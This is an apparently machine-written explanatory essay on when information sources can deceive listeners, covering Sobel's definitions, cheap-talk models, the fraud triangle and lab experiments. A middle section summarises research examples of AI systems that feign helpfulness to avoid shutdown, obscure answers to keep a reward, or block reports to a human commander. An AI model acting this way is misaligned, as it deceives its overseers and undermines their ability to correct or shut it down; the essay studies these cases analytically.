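# When an information source can deceive a listener: divergent goals, claims that cannot be checked, and dependence

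## What deception is and what it requires

Deception, roughly, is leading someone to a belief that is further from the truth than it had to be. A person who buys a used car, follows a doctor's advice or reads a company's accounts forms beliefs based on the word of someone who may know more than they tell. Philosophers have argued about what counts as a lie since Augustine, who listed eight kinds. Game theorists, who study choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, took up the subject much later and asked the more practical question of when misleading someone benefits the deceiver and when it works. Much of the answer depends on whether a few conditions hold at the same time.

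### A source, a message and a listener

The basic model has two parties, a source and a listener, whom game theorists call the "sender" and the "receiver". Chance determines the state of the world, θ, with probabilities that both parties know. The source observes θ and sends a message m. The listener hears m but does not see θ, forms a belief about θ, and acts on it. How well each party does depends on the state and the listener's action. In a used-car sale, the state is the car's condition, the source is the seller, and the action is to buy or walk away.

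Let μ(θ | m) be the probability that the listener gives to state θ after hearing message m. A rational listener uses Bayes's rule to calculate it from how likely each state was beforehand and how often the source sends m in each state. The source and listener are in equilibrium when each correctly expects what the other does and neither would gain by changing its own strategy.

### Lying and deceiving

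In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) strictly distinguishes lying from deceiving. His definition of a lie depends only on the accepted meaning of the words and what the source knows. If a message means "the state is one of these" and the source knows that it is none of them, the message is a lie, however the listener interprets it. Ordinary usage is close to this. In a 1981 experiment that Sobel cites, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay had people judge eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected what people called a lie, but the speaker's belief counted most.

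Deception depends on what the listener comes to believe, so lying and deception can each occur without the other. Suppose every letter of recommendation overstates the candidate and every employer knows by how much. The letters contain lies, but the employers still form accurate beliefs. Sobel calls this puffery.

A true statement can deceive. Say a buyer thinks a used car is equally likely to be sound, to have worn brakes or to have a failing engine, and it actually has worn brakes. The seller says "the engine is fine", which is true. A buyer who takes the words at face value rules out a failing engine and now thinks the car is equally likely to be sound or to have worn brakes. If the seller had mentioned the brakes, the buyer would have been certain of the truth. Researchers call deceiving someone with true statements paltering.

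Sobel's definition covers both cases by comparing the message the source sent with the ones it could have sent. A message m deceives in state θ if the source had some other message n, one that leaves the true state with at least some probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ, where 0 ≤ p < 1 and ρ(θ) = 0.

The belief after m is the belief after n mixed with ρ, which can be any belief that gives the true state zero probability. Equivalently, the true state's odds against every rival state are no better after m than after n, and they are worse against at least one. In the car example, p is one half and ρ gives "sound" probability one.

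Whether the seller deceived the buyer depends on the benchmark. The seller's remark raised the buyer's belief that the brakes were worn from one in three to one in two, which is closer to the truth than silence would have left it. The seller therefore did not deceive the buyer if deception is measured against the buyer's starting belief. Sobel rejects that benchmark because it would sometimes classify a message as deceptive when it had no effect on belief, and would sometimes leave the source no way to avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, the source always has a strategy that deceives nobody, which he proves for any finite set of messages. But his definition also counts withholding information as deception whenever the source could have disclosed everything. The US Federal Trade Commission also treats omissions as potentially deceptive, but unlike Sobel it requires a material effect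 on the consumer.

### Deceiving a listener who knows the strategy

Sobel illustrates the definition with a two-state example without numbers. In a numerical version, states 0 and 1 are equally likely. The source can send message A, whose accepted meaning is "the state is 0", or message B, whose accepted meaning is "the state is 1". It always sends B in state 1, and sends A or B with equal probability in state 0.

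Out of a hundred rounds, fifty are in state 1, and the listener hears B in all of them. The other fifty are in state 0, and the listener hears B in twenty-five and A in twenty-five. The listener therefore hears B seventy-five times, and fifty of those rounds are in state 1, so a rational listener who hears B gives state 1 a probability of 2/3. A listener who hears A is certain that the state is 0.

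Now look at the twenty-five rounds in which the state was 0 and the source said B. The listener gives the truth a probability of 1/3, where message A would have given it a probability of 1. B was deceptive. Yet the listener made no mistake: this listener knows the strategy, applied Bayes's rule correctly, and still ended up further from the truth than necessary in a quarter of all rounds. (In state 1 the same message deceives nobody. The listener's 2/3 falls short of certainty there too, but the source had nothing better to say.)

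More generally, if the source says B in state 0 with probability q, a listener who hears B gives state 1 a probability of 1/(1 + q). The more often the source lies, the less hearing B changes the listener's belief. The listener gives state 1 a probability of 91 per cent if the source lies one time in ten in state 0, and 53 per cent if it lies nine times in ten, barely above the even odds the listener started with.

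### Four conditions, and what happens without each

The source can deceive the listener in this example because four conditions hold. The source knows something relevant to the listener's decision that the listener does not (an information advantage). What the listener believes or does changes with what the source says (reliance). In some situations, the source would rather the listener believed or did something other than what the truth supports (goal divergence). The listener cannot check the message easily enough, or soon enough, to act on the result (a verification gap). Removing one condition at a time while keeping the others helps show what each contributes.

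Without an information advantage for the source, the listener sees the state directly, and no message changes the listener's belief. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) prove a version of this for games in general in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. They show that nobody has an incentive to signal a fact to a party who already observes it, and so nobody has an incentive to deceive that party about it.

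A source's lies do not deceive a listener who does not rely on them. Sobel illustrates this with an example from Vincent Crawford's study of statements about intentions. One player announces "I am going to play UP" before a game in which the two sides' interests are directly opposed. In equilibrium between fully rational players, the listener ignores the announcement because a rival would make it either way. The statement may be a lie, but the listener's belief does not depend on it, so no deception takes place. The listener may still be wrong about the state, but the source is not responsible for the error. A listener who ignores the source also loses any true information in its messages, which is a serious loss for someone with nobody else to ask.

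It is less clear that removing goal divergence prevents deception. Sobel shows that if the source and listener want the same outcome in every state, no equilibrium message leaves the listener worse off, because the source picks the message that leads to the best result for both. He does not show that deception disappears, since beliefs can still end up further from the truth than they needed to be, as long as the difference has no effect on payoffs.

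The goals may diverge only over what the listener should believe. A doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis may want only the patient's good, but by Sobel's definition the doctor deceives, because the patient ends up with a less accurate belief than the doctor could have given. Sobel treats harm separately, calling a message damaging if another message would have led the listener to a decision that is better for the listener in the true state. He proves that, for a listener who responds optimally, deception is damaging when the message moves the belief directly away from the truth and changes what the listener does. Sobel mentions two ways deception could still be kind. The knowledge itself may hurt the patient, which payoffs from decisions do not capture, or the doctor may expect the patient to act self-destructively on the truth. Outside such cases, the claim that deception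 is for the listener's own good looks weak.

With no verification gap, the listener checks the claim before acting on it, and so decides as if it had seen the state from the beginning. The source has an information advantage at first, but there is a verification gap only if the listener still cannot check the claim when it decides. A check that arrives after the decision does not close the gap, although a penalty that follows the check may change what the source wants to say.

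### When the risk is live

Each of these conditions is a matter of degree. A car buyer, for example, might know a little about cars, partly trust the seller, and be able to pay a mechanic for an inspection. Deception is a real risk when all four conditions hold strongly enough that the source would benefit from deceiving the listener and the deception would change what the listener does.

Suppose a buyer needs to be at least 60 per cent sure of state 1 before buying. Since B produces a belief of 1/(1 + q), the buyer goes on buying as long as the source lies in no more than two thirds of the bad states. For a buyer who insists on 75 per cent, the limit is one third. A more cautious listener tolerates less deception, but still tolerates some unless they demand certainty.

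An example that Sobel takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász gives the source a reason to lie only some of the time. There are again two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The source earns a fixed gain whenever it reports state 1, but pays a penalty larger than the gain if the state is 0 and the listener checks. The listener tries to name a number as close to the state as possible and loses the square of the error. The listener can first pay to learn the state for certain, at a cost that varies among listeners and that the source cannot see. In the equilibrium, which Sobel describes in general terms, the source is honest in state 1 and randomizes between lying and telling the truth in state 0, and listeners check reports of state 1 only when their cost of checking is low.

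A numerical example shows how lying and checking can be in equilibrium. Suppose the penalty is four times the gain. In state 0, the source is then indifferent between lying and honesty when one listener in four checks. If the source lies half the time in that state, a listener who does not check names 2/3 and has an expected loss of 2/9, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2/9. If a quarter of listeners have costs that low, neither the source nor any listener has a reason to change what they do. That quarter catch the lie, while the rest know that the source lies half the time in state 0 but still act on 2/3, because checking would cost them more than it is worth.

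Cheaper checking helps here because listeners will check when they are less suspicious, so the source has to lie less. But the lying stops completely only if that quarter of listeners can check for free. If checks cost anything, listeners with no doubt left would have no reason to pay for one, and the source could start lying again.

### Does knowing the source's motives protect the listener?

Deception happens in the example above even though everyone knows what the source wants. The same is true in poker, where every player knows the others want the pot, but a large bet on a weak hand still makes opponents fold. Sobel points out that bluffing is consistent with rational play on both sides, and that it requires no lie, since a bet has no accepted meaning in the language. He also discusses Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee's model of military feints, in which an attacker who knows which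 of two fronts matters more sometimes commits resources to the other. The defender understands the attacker's aims completely but still sometimes sends troops to the wrong place.

Not everyone would call this deception. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, hold that deceiving means inducing false beliefs and exploiting them, and that such beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior odds and the source's actual strategy. Their view has some merit. The listener who hears B and thinks "2/3" is right two thirds of the time. Averaged over all rounds, including those that produce A, the listener's belief in state 1 is exactly one half, as it should be. If a source exaggerates predictably and the listener allows for it, it seems odd to say the listener was fooled.

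The disagreement is about what a listener's belief should be compared with. Kartik and his co-authors compare it with what the listener's evidence supports, which a rational listener's belief always matches. Sobel compares it with what the source could have conveyed given the actual state of the world, and even a rational listener's belief can fall short of that. He grants that such a listener is not deceived "on average", but that is little comfort to a patient deciding about one operation or a buyer deciding about one car. Sobel's comparison therefore seems better for determining when a source can mislead someone in a way that harms them.

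He acknowledges that the definition may permit "too much" deception, because with more than two states many beliefs count as a diluted version of some better belief. He therefore adds a stricter notion, strong deception, in which the alternative message would have moved the listener from the belief after m straight towards the truth. The two notions coincide when there are only two states, but few messages meet the stricter one when there are more.

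Knowing the source's motives still helps, because the listener can discount what the source says. If the discount is accurate and each state produces its own message, as with the letters of recommendation, no deception remains. But discounting cannot distinguish between two states in which the source says the same thing. How much a source with a known bias can communicate at all is a separate problem with fairly exact answers.

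### Sources without clear intentions

Most philosophers define deception as intentional, but this is hard to apply to a source such as a computer program or a large organisation, where it is difficult to say who intended what. In their 2022 paper, Ward and colleagues instead define an incentive to deceive in three steps, using only incentives and behaviour. At an equilibrium, a source has an incentive to influence the listener if there is some strategy, worse for the source, under which the listener would have acted differently. It has an incentive to signal a fact if that influence would vanish once the listener could observe the fact directly. It has an incentive to deceive about the fact if, in addition, the listener acts differently from how they would have acted had they observed it.

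Their running example is an AI system whose goals are equally likely to match or oppose a human's. The system learns which is the case and chooses whether to help people, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 10 points for staying on and loses 10 if it is shut down. It also gains 1 point for acting on its own preference and loses 1 for acting against it. A system with opposed goals therefore helps, because it scores 9 by helping and staying on, and −9 by refusing and being shut down. At equilibrium, both kinds of system always help and the human never shuts either down, whereas a human who could see the system's goals would shut it down half the time. This example meets all three steps of the definition, none of which refers to what the system believes or intends.

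Another of their examples, adapted from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, complicates the list of conditions. A program is rewarded for accurately describing the position of a diamond, and it uses coordinates so precise that its human operator cannot tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. The program gains nothing from the operator's ignorance, but it would lose its reward if it gave a clearer description. Goal divergence therefore has to include sources that are rewarded for something unrelated to what the listener believes.

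The other example concerns a system whose goal is to prevent nuclear launches, whatever the consequences. It can block an intelligence report on its way to a human commander, but it has not read the report. If an incoming attack is already thought unlikely, the commander will not launch without news, so the system blocks the report. If an attack is thought likely, the system lets the report through because it might show that none is coming. Blocking the report is deceptive by Ward and colleagues' definition. Since the system knows no more than the commander does, the example shows that an information advantage can consist solely of control over what the listener finds out.

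It is debatable whether such cases count as deception. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, makes intention a requirement again and defines it in terms of behaviour. A source intends an effect if achieving it was the reason for the source's choice, so that it would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place. A party believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false. Deception then requires that the source intends the listener's decision, that the listener believes a false claim, and that the source does not believe that claim.

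They test this definition on the example of an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. A rival attacks only if it sees the army retreat. A weak army would rather retreat, but it cares more about avoiding an attack, so it stands its ground, as a strong army would. When the army is weak, the rival therefore wrongly believes it is strong. The definition excludes honest mistakes, such as when a tennis umpire sees the ball wrongly and calls it in good faith, or when a submarine crew's truthful message about a minefield arrives garbled. The diamond program would not count as a deceiver either, because the operator's confusion does not affect its choice.

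Anyone who has to assign blame will want the later version. The earlier one is more useful to a listener deciding whether to act on a message, since a belief produced as a side effect leads to the same bad decision as one produced on purpose. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a test broad enough to cover omissions, side effects and blocked reports does little to identify which of them has occurred.

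### Fraud and AI deception: two similar lists

Criminologists and auditors have long used a similar list for fraud, based on Donald Cressey's research on embezzlers. According to Cressey, quoted in AGA's *The Fraud Triangle*, trusted persons violate their trust when they have a financial problem they cannot share, see that they can solve it secretly by abusing their position, and find words that let them keep thinking of themselves as trustworthy. Auditors shortened this to pressure, opportunity and rationalization. *AS 2401*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, lists all three as generally present when fraud occurs. An archived PCAOB standard, *AU Section 316A*, lists only pressure and opportunity.

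Pressure corresponds to goal divergence, and opportunity to the verification gap. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *The "Fraud Triangle"* describes opportunity as a weakness in internal controls together with the belief that nobody will notice. Reliance is not one of the three corners only because Cressey studied people who already held a position of trust. A note from Wichita State University's auditors (2019) compares the triangle to the one used in fire-prevention education, where removing oxygen, heat or fuel puts the fire out, and the switch-off test rests on the same idea.

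Rationalization has no counterpart among the four conditions. It applies to human sources, many of whom are reluctant to lie: Sobel cites laboratory experiments in which many people refuse to lie for money. A good excuse reduces that reluctance, so a smaller gain is enough to motivate deception. Rationalization therefore affects the strength of the motive and is not a further requirement, since a source with no scruples about lying needs no excuse.

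*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI systems, gives the list of conditions closest to the one here. It also defines deception without reference to intention. A signal is deceptive if the listener's resulting action benefits or could benefit the source, if that action is a reasonable response to what the listener believes, and if this belief differs from the source's own. Sobel's model instead compares the listener's belief with the true state. Under the survey's definition, a mistaken source that tries to mislead can deceive a listener into believing something true, an odd result that the survey openly accepts.

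In one account, deception has three causes: an incentive, a capability and a trigger. The incentive is roughly goal divergence, and it comes from how a system was trained. Triggers include gaps in supervision (the same thing as verification gaps), unfamiliar conditions and pressure from the environment. Capability means that the system can perceive its situation, plan, and carry out the plan. The four conditions assume this capability, which is reasonable for a car dealer but less so for a simple program.

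The three causes leave out the listener. Chen and colleagues write that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" once external conditions trigger them. That may be a fair guess about what such systems will attempt, but their success also depends on whether a listener acts on what they say, which the listener can partly control.

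## Known differences of interest: how bias limits what can be said

A client who knows that a financial adviser earns a commission can allow for it when judging the adviser's recommendations. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much the adviser can still communicate. The model assumes that messages are free to send, bind nobody, and cannot be verified by the listener. Under these assumptions, the adviser can still communicate in broad categories, which get broader as the two sides' interests move apart. Beyond a certain point, the adviser can communicate nothing.

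Cheap talk can be informative when people's interests overlap enough, as in an example from Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*. Each villager in a group has a cost of going hunting that only they know, and it may be slightly above 1. A hunt succeeds only if everybody joins, and then each villager gains 1. Without talking, nobody hunts, because nobody can count on all the others. Now suppose each villager first says "yes" or "no", and they hunt only if everyone says "yes". Villagers with costs below 1 have no reason to say "no", and those with costs above 1 have no reason to say "yes", so their answers are informative.

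### Why exact reports fail and vague ones work

Let the state θ be the share of savings that the client ought to put into a certain fund. It is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Only the adviser knows θ. The client invests a share y and loses (y − θ)², so the client wants y to equal θ. The adviser loses (y − θ − b)², and so wants the client to invest b more than θ. Both know b. If b is 1/20 and the right share for the client is 40 per cent, the adviser wants the client to invest 45 per cent.

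The adviser cannot credibly report exact figures. If the client took every figure literally, the adviser would say 45 when the truth was 40. If the client subtracted five points to correct for this, the adviser would say 50. Whatever rule the client uses to work out the exact truth from the reported figure, the adviser gains by reporting a slightly higher figure.

Now suppose the adviser can say only "a little", "some" or "a lot". Each step up raises the client's investment by far more than five points, so an adviser who wants the client to invest slightly more than the truth supports will usually prefer the accurate category to the next one up. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium, the source divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true state.

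Dean's slides derive the boundaries of these intervals (he puts the bias on the listener's side, which reverses the sign of b). Call the boundaries a(0) = 0, a(1), a(2) and so on up to a(N) = 1. A client who learns only that θ lies between a(i−1) and a(i) does best to choose the midpoint. At the boundary a(i), the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories. If the adviser preferred the higher category there, an adviser with a state just below the boundary would prefer it too, and would overstate. The adviser's ideal investment at the boundary, a(i) + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

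a(i) + b − [a(i−1) + a(i)]/2 = [a(i) + a(i+1)]/2 − a(i) − b

This simplifies to

a(i+1) = 2a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b.

In other words, each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has width w, then N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

For b = 1/20, this allows at most three intervals, with boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. The client invests about 7 per cent after hearing "a little", 30 per cent after "some" and 73 per cent after "a lot". An adviser who thinks 40 per cent is right would like the client to invest 45, and says "some" because 30 is closer to 45 than 73 is.

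Higher categories are wider. An adviser who says "a little" is speaking against their own interest, and the client can narrow θ to a range of about 13 percentage points. If the adviser says "a lot", the client is left with a range of more than 50 points, because an adviser would be tempted to exaggerate into this category.

Averaged over all states, the client's squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 (one twelfth) if the two never spoke. The table gives the same calculation for other biases.

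| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Listener's expected loss | Source's expected loss | Source's loss if it could commit to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.01 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |

Two intervals are possible only if 4b is less than 1, so once the bias b reaches 1/4, a single interval covers every state and the client learns nothing.

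These figures assume that the two sides use as many categories as the bias allows, which they may not. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the source's words have no connection to the state and the listener ignores them. With a bias of 1/20, there is also an equilibrium with two categories, in which the listener's expected loss is 0.023. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most categories before the source learns the state, but the model does not guarantee that they will reach it.

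### Who pays for the bias

The adviser's expected loss is the client's expected loss plus b². The client allows for the adviser's bias, so the average investment is one half in every equilibrium, and the adviser never gets the higher average they want. The bias also makes the client's decisions less accurate, which hurts the adviser as well.

An adviser with any bias would therefore expect to gain if it could commit to honesty before learning the state. At a bias of 1/20, its expected loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025. Even at a bias of 1/4, where cheap talk conveys nothing, both sides would prefer complete honesty to silence. But once the adviser knows θ, it is always tempted to report a slightly higher figure, and the client knows this.

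Frechette (2017) tested the effect of commitment in the laboratory. When receivers could not verify claims, senders who could commit in advance to a way of reporting conveyed more information than those who could not, and they conveyed even more when the receiver was harder to persuade. They still conveyed less than the theory predicts. When receivers could verify the information, commitment reduced how much senders conveyed.

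None of this requires anyone to hold a false belief. A client who hears "some" correctly concludes that θ is between 0.133 and 0.467. Sobel proves that every equilibrium outcome of the model can arise with messages that are true but vague, and without deception. He counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the listener further from the truth than another message would have. If θ is 0.4, neither "a little" nor "a lot" would bring the client closer to the truth. In the previous section's two-state example, by contrast, the source could have sent a message that revealed the truth, but sometimes sent the other one.

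The result shows that deception can be avoided, but it can still happen. Suppose the client would take an unexpected remark, such as "put nothing in", to mean that θ is exactly 0. With b = 1/20, an adviser who knows that θ is 0 wants the client to invest 5 per cent. Saying "a little" leads the client to invest 7 per cent, which the adviser prefers to no investment, so the adviser does not make the remark that would have told the client the exact truth. Sobel counts this as deception, and it can affect all states below some small threshold.

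The model also allows lying. Sobel describes an analysis he did with Navin Kartik in which messages run from low to high, and higher messages never lead to lower actions. The only equilibrium that survives their test uses the highest messages available. Sources therefore systematically exaggerate, but listeners understand what the exaggerated messages mean, as they do with the inflated letters of recommendation.

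### Total conflict

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the source wants the listener to be nearly right. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely states and the listener guesses which one holds. The listener wins 1 if the guess is right, and the source wins 1 if it is wrong. The listener can win half the time by ignoring the source, and the source can keep the listener from doing better by saying the same thing in both states. Their winnings always add up to 1, so in equilibrium neither can win more than half the time, and the source's words cannot improve the listener's guesses.

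The essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes how this happens over time. If a signal occurred more often in one state than the other, listeners would learn to use it, and the source would then gain by changing how it signals until the correlation disappeared. Signals in such a game never acquire a meaning, so a liar has nothing to misuse. The argument applies only to cheap talk, not to bluffs in poker or feints in war.

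Deceptive cheap talk therefore needs some shared interest to exploit. The essay's example is a firefly approaching a new area, which contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest otherwise. At first only mates flash a certain signal. Then predators evolve to copy it. A firefly that sees the flash now faces a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. The predator's imitation works as long as those odds are good enough to make approaching worthwhile. If predators sent enough of the flashes, prey would do better to stay away, and the signal would be useless to mates and predators alike. (The prey's difficulty is that it does not know which kind of source it faces, a problem that the next section takes up.)

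### How people behave

People differ from the players in these models in two ways that matter here: many dislike lying, and many believe more than they should.

In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) measured people's reluctance to lie. A sender knew how two options would divide some money between the sender and a receiver. The receiver chose between them without knowing the amounts, and had only the sender's message about which option would earn the receiver more. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36 per cent of senders lied. This fell to 17 per cent when the lie gained the sender $1 but cost the receiver $10, and rose to 52 per cent when both amounts were $10. About 78 per cent of receivers followed the message.

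The senders seemed to weigh their own gain against the other person's loss. To test whether they minded lying or only the unfair result, Gneezy also had people choose between the same divisions directly, with no message involved. In those versions 66, 42 and 90 per cent took the option better for themselves, so a good number of people would take the money but not lie for it.

Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, suggest a simpler reading of the same data, in which some people may never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result. Dividing Gneezy's lying rates by the corresponding rates of selfish choice gives 55, 40 and 58 per cent, which is consistent with about half of people being willing to lie whatever the amounts. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments and could not reject this hypothesis either. On their reading, a larger loss for the victim reduces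 lying only because fewer people want the victim to suffer it, so it would not deter a source that does not care about the victim.

Later studies cast doubt on how far the aversion to lying goes. Behnk and Reuben (2021), in *On lies and hard truths*, compared lying with bringing about an unfair result by telling the truth, and did not find that people behaved less selfishly when being selfish required a lie. *Who never tells a lie?* looks at a game in which both players earn more if the receiver guesses a die roll wrongly. A significant fraction of senders told the truth anyway, but when asked, the vast majority of them said they had expected the receiver not to follow their message, so their honesty may not reflect a pure aversion to lying. Two further experiments found no evidence of such an aversion.

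Even a sender who is averse to lying may mislead the listener in other ways. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which senders with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. A listener who counts on a sender's reluctance to lie should therefore pay attention to what the sender leaves out.

Gneezy's receivers did not know what the sender stood to gain, so their trust reveals little about how people treat a source with a known bias. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), a working paper published in revised form in 2006, tested this directly. In each round of the experiment, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, a sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it. The receiver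 then picked a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's pick was higher than the true number by d. Both could see the payoffs, and no two people were paired more than once.

With d = 0.5, the theory allows complete honesty. With d = 1.2, the sender can only separate 1 and 3 from the higher numbers, and with d = 2, the sender can only separate 1 from the rest. With d = 4, messages should carry no information and the receiver should always pick 5. The next table compares these predictions with what people did, using correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

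| d | True number and message: predicted | Observed | Message and choice: predicted | Observed | True number and choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The results fit the main prediction well, since a larger bias led to less informative messages and less trust. But for every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the theory allows. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

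It did not help the receivers. With d = 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, but would have earned about 71.6 by ignoring every message and always picking 5. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. The messages did contain information, but receivers took them too literally. When the message was "5", for example, the true number averaged 3.25, and was 1 in 44 per cent of cases. On average, receivers did worse by listening even though they knew exactly how the sender's interests differed from theirs. This is probably the most important qualification to the theory's reassuring result about known bias, because a listener also has to work out what the bias implies.

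Practice did not fix the problem, at least within the 31 rounds of the longest session. Cai and Wang attribute this to differences in how deeply people reason. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe what they are told. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed and adds 4 to the true number where possible, and a receiver who expects this subtracts 4. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of the types in this scheme. Losses occur when the types do not match, as when a receiver who believes the message is paired with a sender who exaggerates.

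Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast this kind of explanation with one based on a preference for telling the truth. If senders overcommunicate because they dislike lying, a clever source might still reveal the extra information, but if they do so because they have not thought the game through, a more sophisticated source would exploit the same trusting listeners more thoroughly.

Overcommunication has appeared in several versions of the experiment. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found a similar pattern among Taiwanese subjects, both in the game with five numbers and in a simpler one with three. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, write that 25 years of experiments have established that bias affects the information conveyed and that the exact equilibrium predictions fail. They suspected that limiting senders to numbers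 might have artificially encouraged exaggeration, so they let senders write free text. Both overcommunication and exaggeration persisted, and senders benefited more than receivers.

### Aligning the rewards

Since information is lost because b is greater than zero, an obvious remedy is to change what the source earns. Suppose the adviser earns a commission c on each unit the client invests and also bears a fraction s of the client's loss. The adviser's payoff is then cy − s(y − θ)², which is highest at y = θ + c/(2s). The bias is therefore

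b = c/(2s).

Halving the commission or doubling the adviser's stake halves the bias. If b starts at 1/20, either change would allow a fourth category and roughly halve the client's expected loss, from 0.016 to 0.008. This is the argument for shared stakes, such as an adviser putting their own money into whatever they recommend.

A flat fee sets c to zero and removes the bias entirely, provided the adviser still has some stake in the result. With no stake either, the adviser has no reason to mislead the client but also no reason to take any trouble over the advice. Fiduciary duties, which legally oblige advisers to put the client's interests first, add a stake in the form of liability for bad advice, but only to the extent that a court can tell biased advice from honest advice that turned out badly. (Sellers who both diagnose a problem and fix it can use another version of the remedy, earning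 the same margin on every treatment.)

Ballyk, in a paper on paternalistic persuasion, cites studies in which commissions unduly influenced financial advisers' recommendations, as did the advisers' own risk preferences and gaps in their knowledge. Changing the commission would not address the other two. Ballyk also cites evidence that people often reject financial and medical recommendations from those they distrust, so aligning an adviser's interests with the client's may achieve little if the client cannot see the alignment. A second paper, on strategic communication, uses a laboratory experiment to study why even senders whose interests match the receiver's may fail to send the best recommendation. One difficulty in that setting is that the receiver initially favours a particular action and must be willing to follow advice to change it.

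The more basic limit is that a contract can only reward what someone can measure. Suppose the measure differs slightly from the client's real interest, so that it is highest when the client invests θ + δ. The adviser's bias is then δ + c/(2s), and a bigger stake shrinks only the second term. The diamond program from the previous section had this problem, since its reward did not depend on whether its operator understood the answer. Likewise, if a client is saving for retirement in thirty years but the adviser's pay depends on this year's return, a bigger stake only gives the adviser a stronger reason to recommend whatever will do well this year.

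## Hidden motives, reputation and credulous listeners

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the client knows exactly how far the adviser's interests differ from their own. Real clients often do not know whether an adviser earns a commission, and those who do may still discount the advice too little. In either case, a source can deceive even wary people.

### Honest sources and biased ones

Suppose a company's prospects are equally likely to be good or bad, and an investor hears from one analyst picked at random. Honest analysts report what they know, while biased analysts always say "good", perhaps because their bank wants the company's business. The investor knows how common each kind of analyst is but doesn't know which kind this one is.

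If a share h of analysts are honest, the investor is in the same position as a listener with one source that lies in a fraction 1 − h of bad states. By the earlier formula, the investor's belief that prospects are good after hearing "good" is 1/(2 − h). It rises from 0.5 to 0.83 if 80 per cent of analysts are honest, but only to 0.56 if 20 per cent are.

A biased analyst is therefore most persuasive where biased analysts are rare, because the investor knows that most analysts are honest. Biased analysts also harm honest ones, since nobody fully believes an honest analyst's good news. If the investor buys only when at least 60 per cent sure that a company is good, biased analysts can sell bad companies as long as at least a third of all analysts are honest. Below that share, no analyst can persuade the investor to buy, so an honest analyst cannot sell a good company either. The investor can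 always believe bad news, because only honest analysts report it.

Morgan and Stocken's *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (2003) finds the same asymmetry in a fuller model where honest analysts also choose their words strategically. Analysts whose interests match the investor's can credibly convey unfavourable information under certain conditions, but they can never credibly convey favourable information. Any doubt about the analyst's incentives rules out full revelation.

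A simplified version shows why even a tiny doubt has this effect. Suppose the company's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and honest analysts report it truthfully. Biased analysts want the investors' estimate to be as high as possible. If they all reported 1, investors would learn to distrust that figure, so they do better to spread their reports over a range of high values, where investors can't tell them from honest analysts with good news. In equilibrium, investors treat every report above some level x as if it were x.

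To find x, take any report m above it. The honest analysts who send it have companies worth m, while the biased ones have companies worth 1/2 on average, and the mixture has to average x. Adding this up over all reports from x to 1 gives

h(1 − x)² = (1 − h)(2x − 1).

| Share of honest analysts | Belief after "good", with two states | Highest value an investor will credit, with values from 0 to 1 |
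|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.53 |

If one analyst in a hundred is biased, an honest analyst who knows that a company is worth 1 can get investors to value it at no more than 0.91. Investors take reports below 0.91 at face value.

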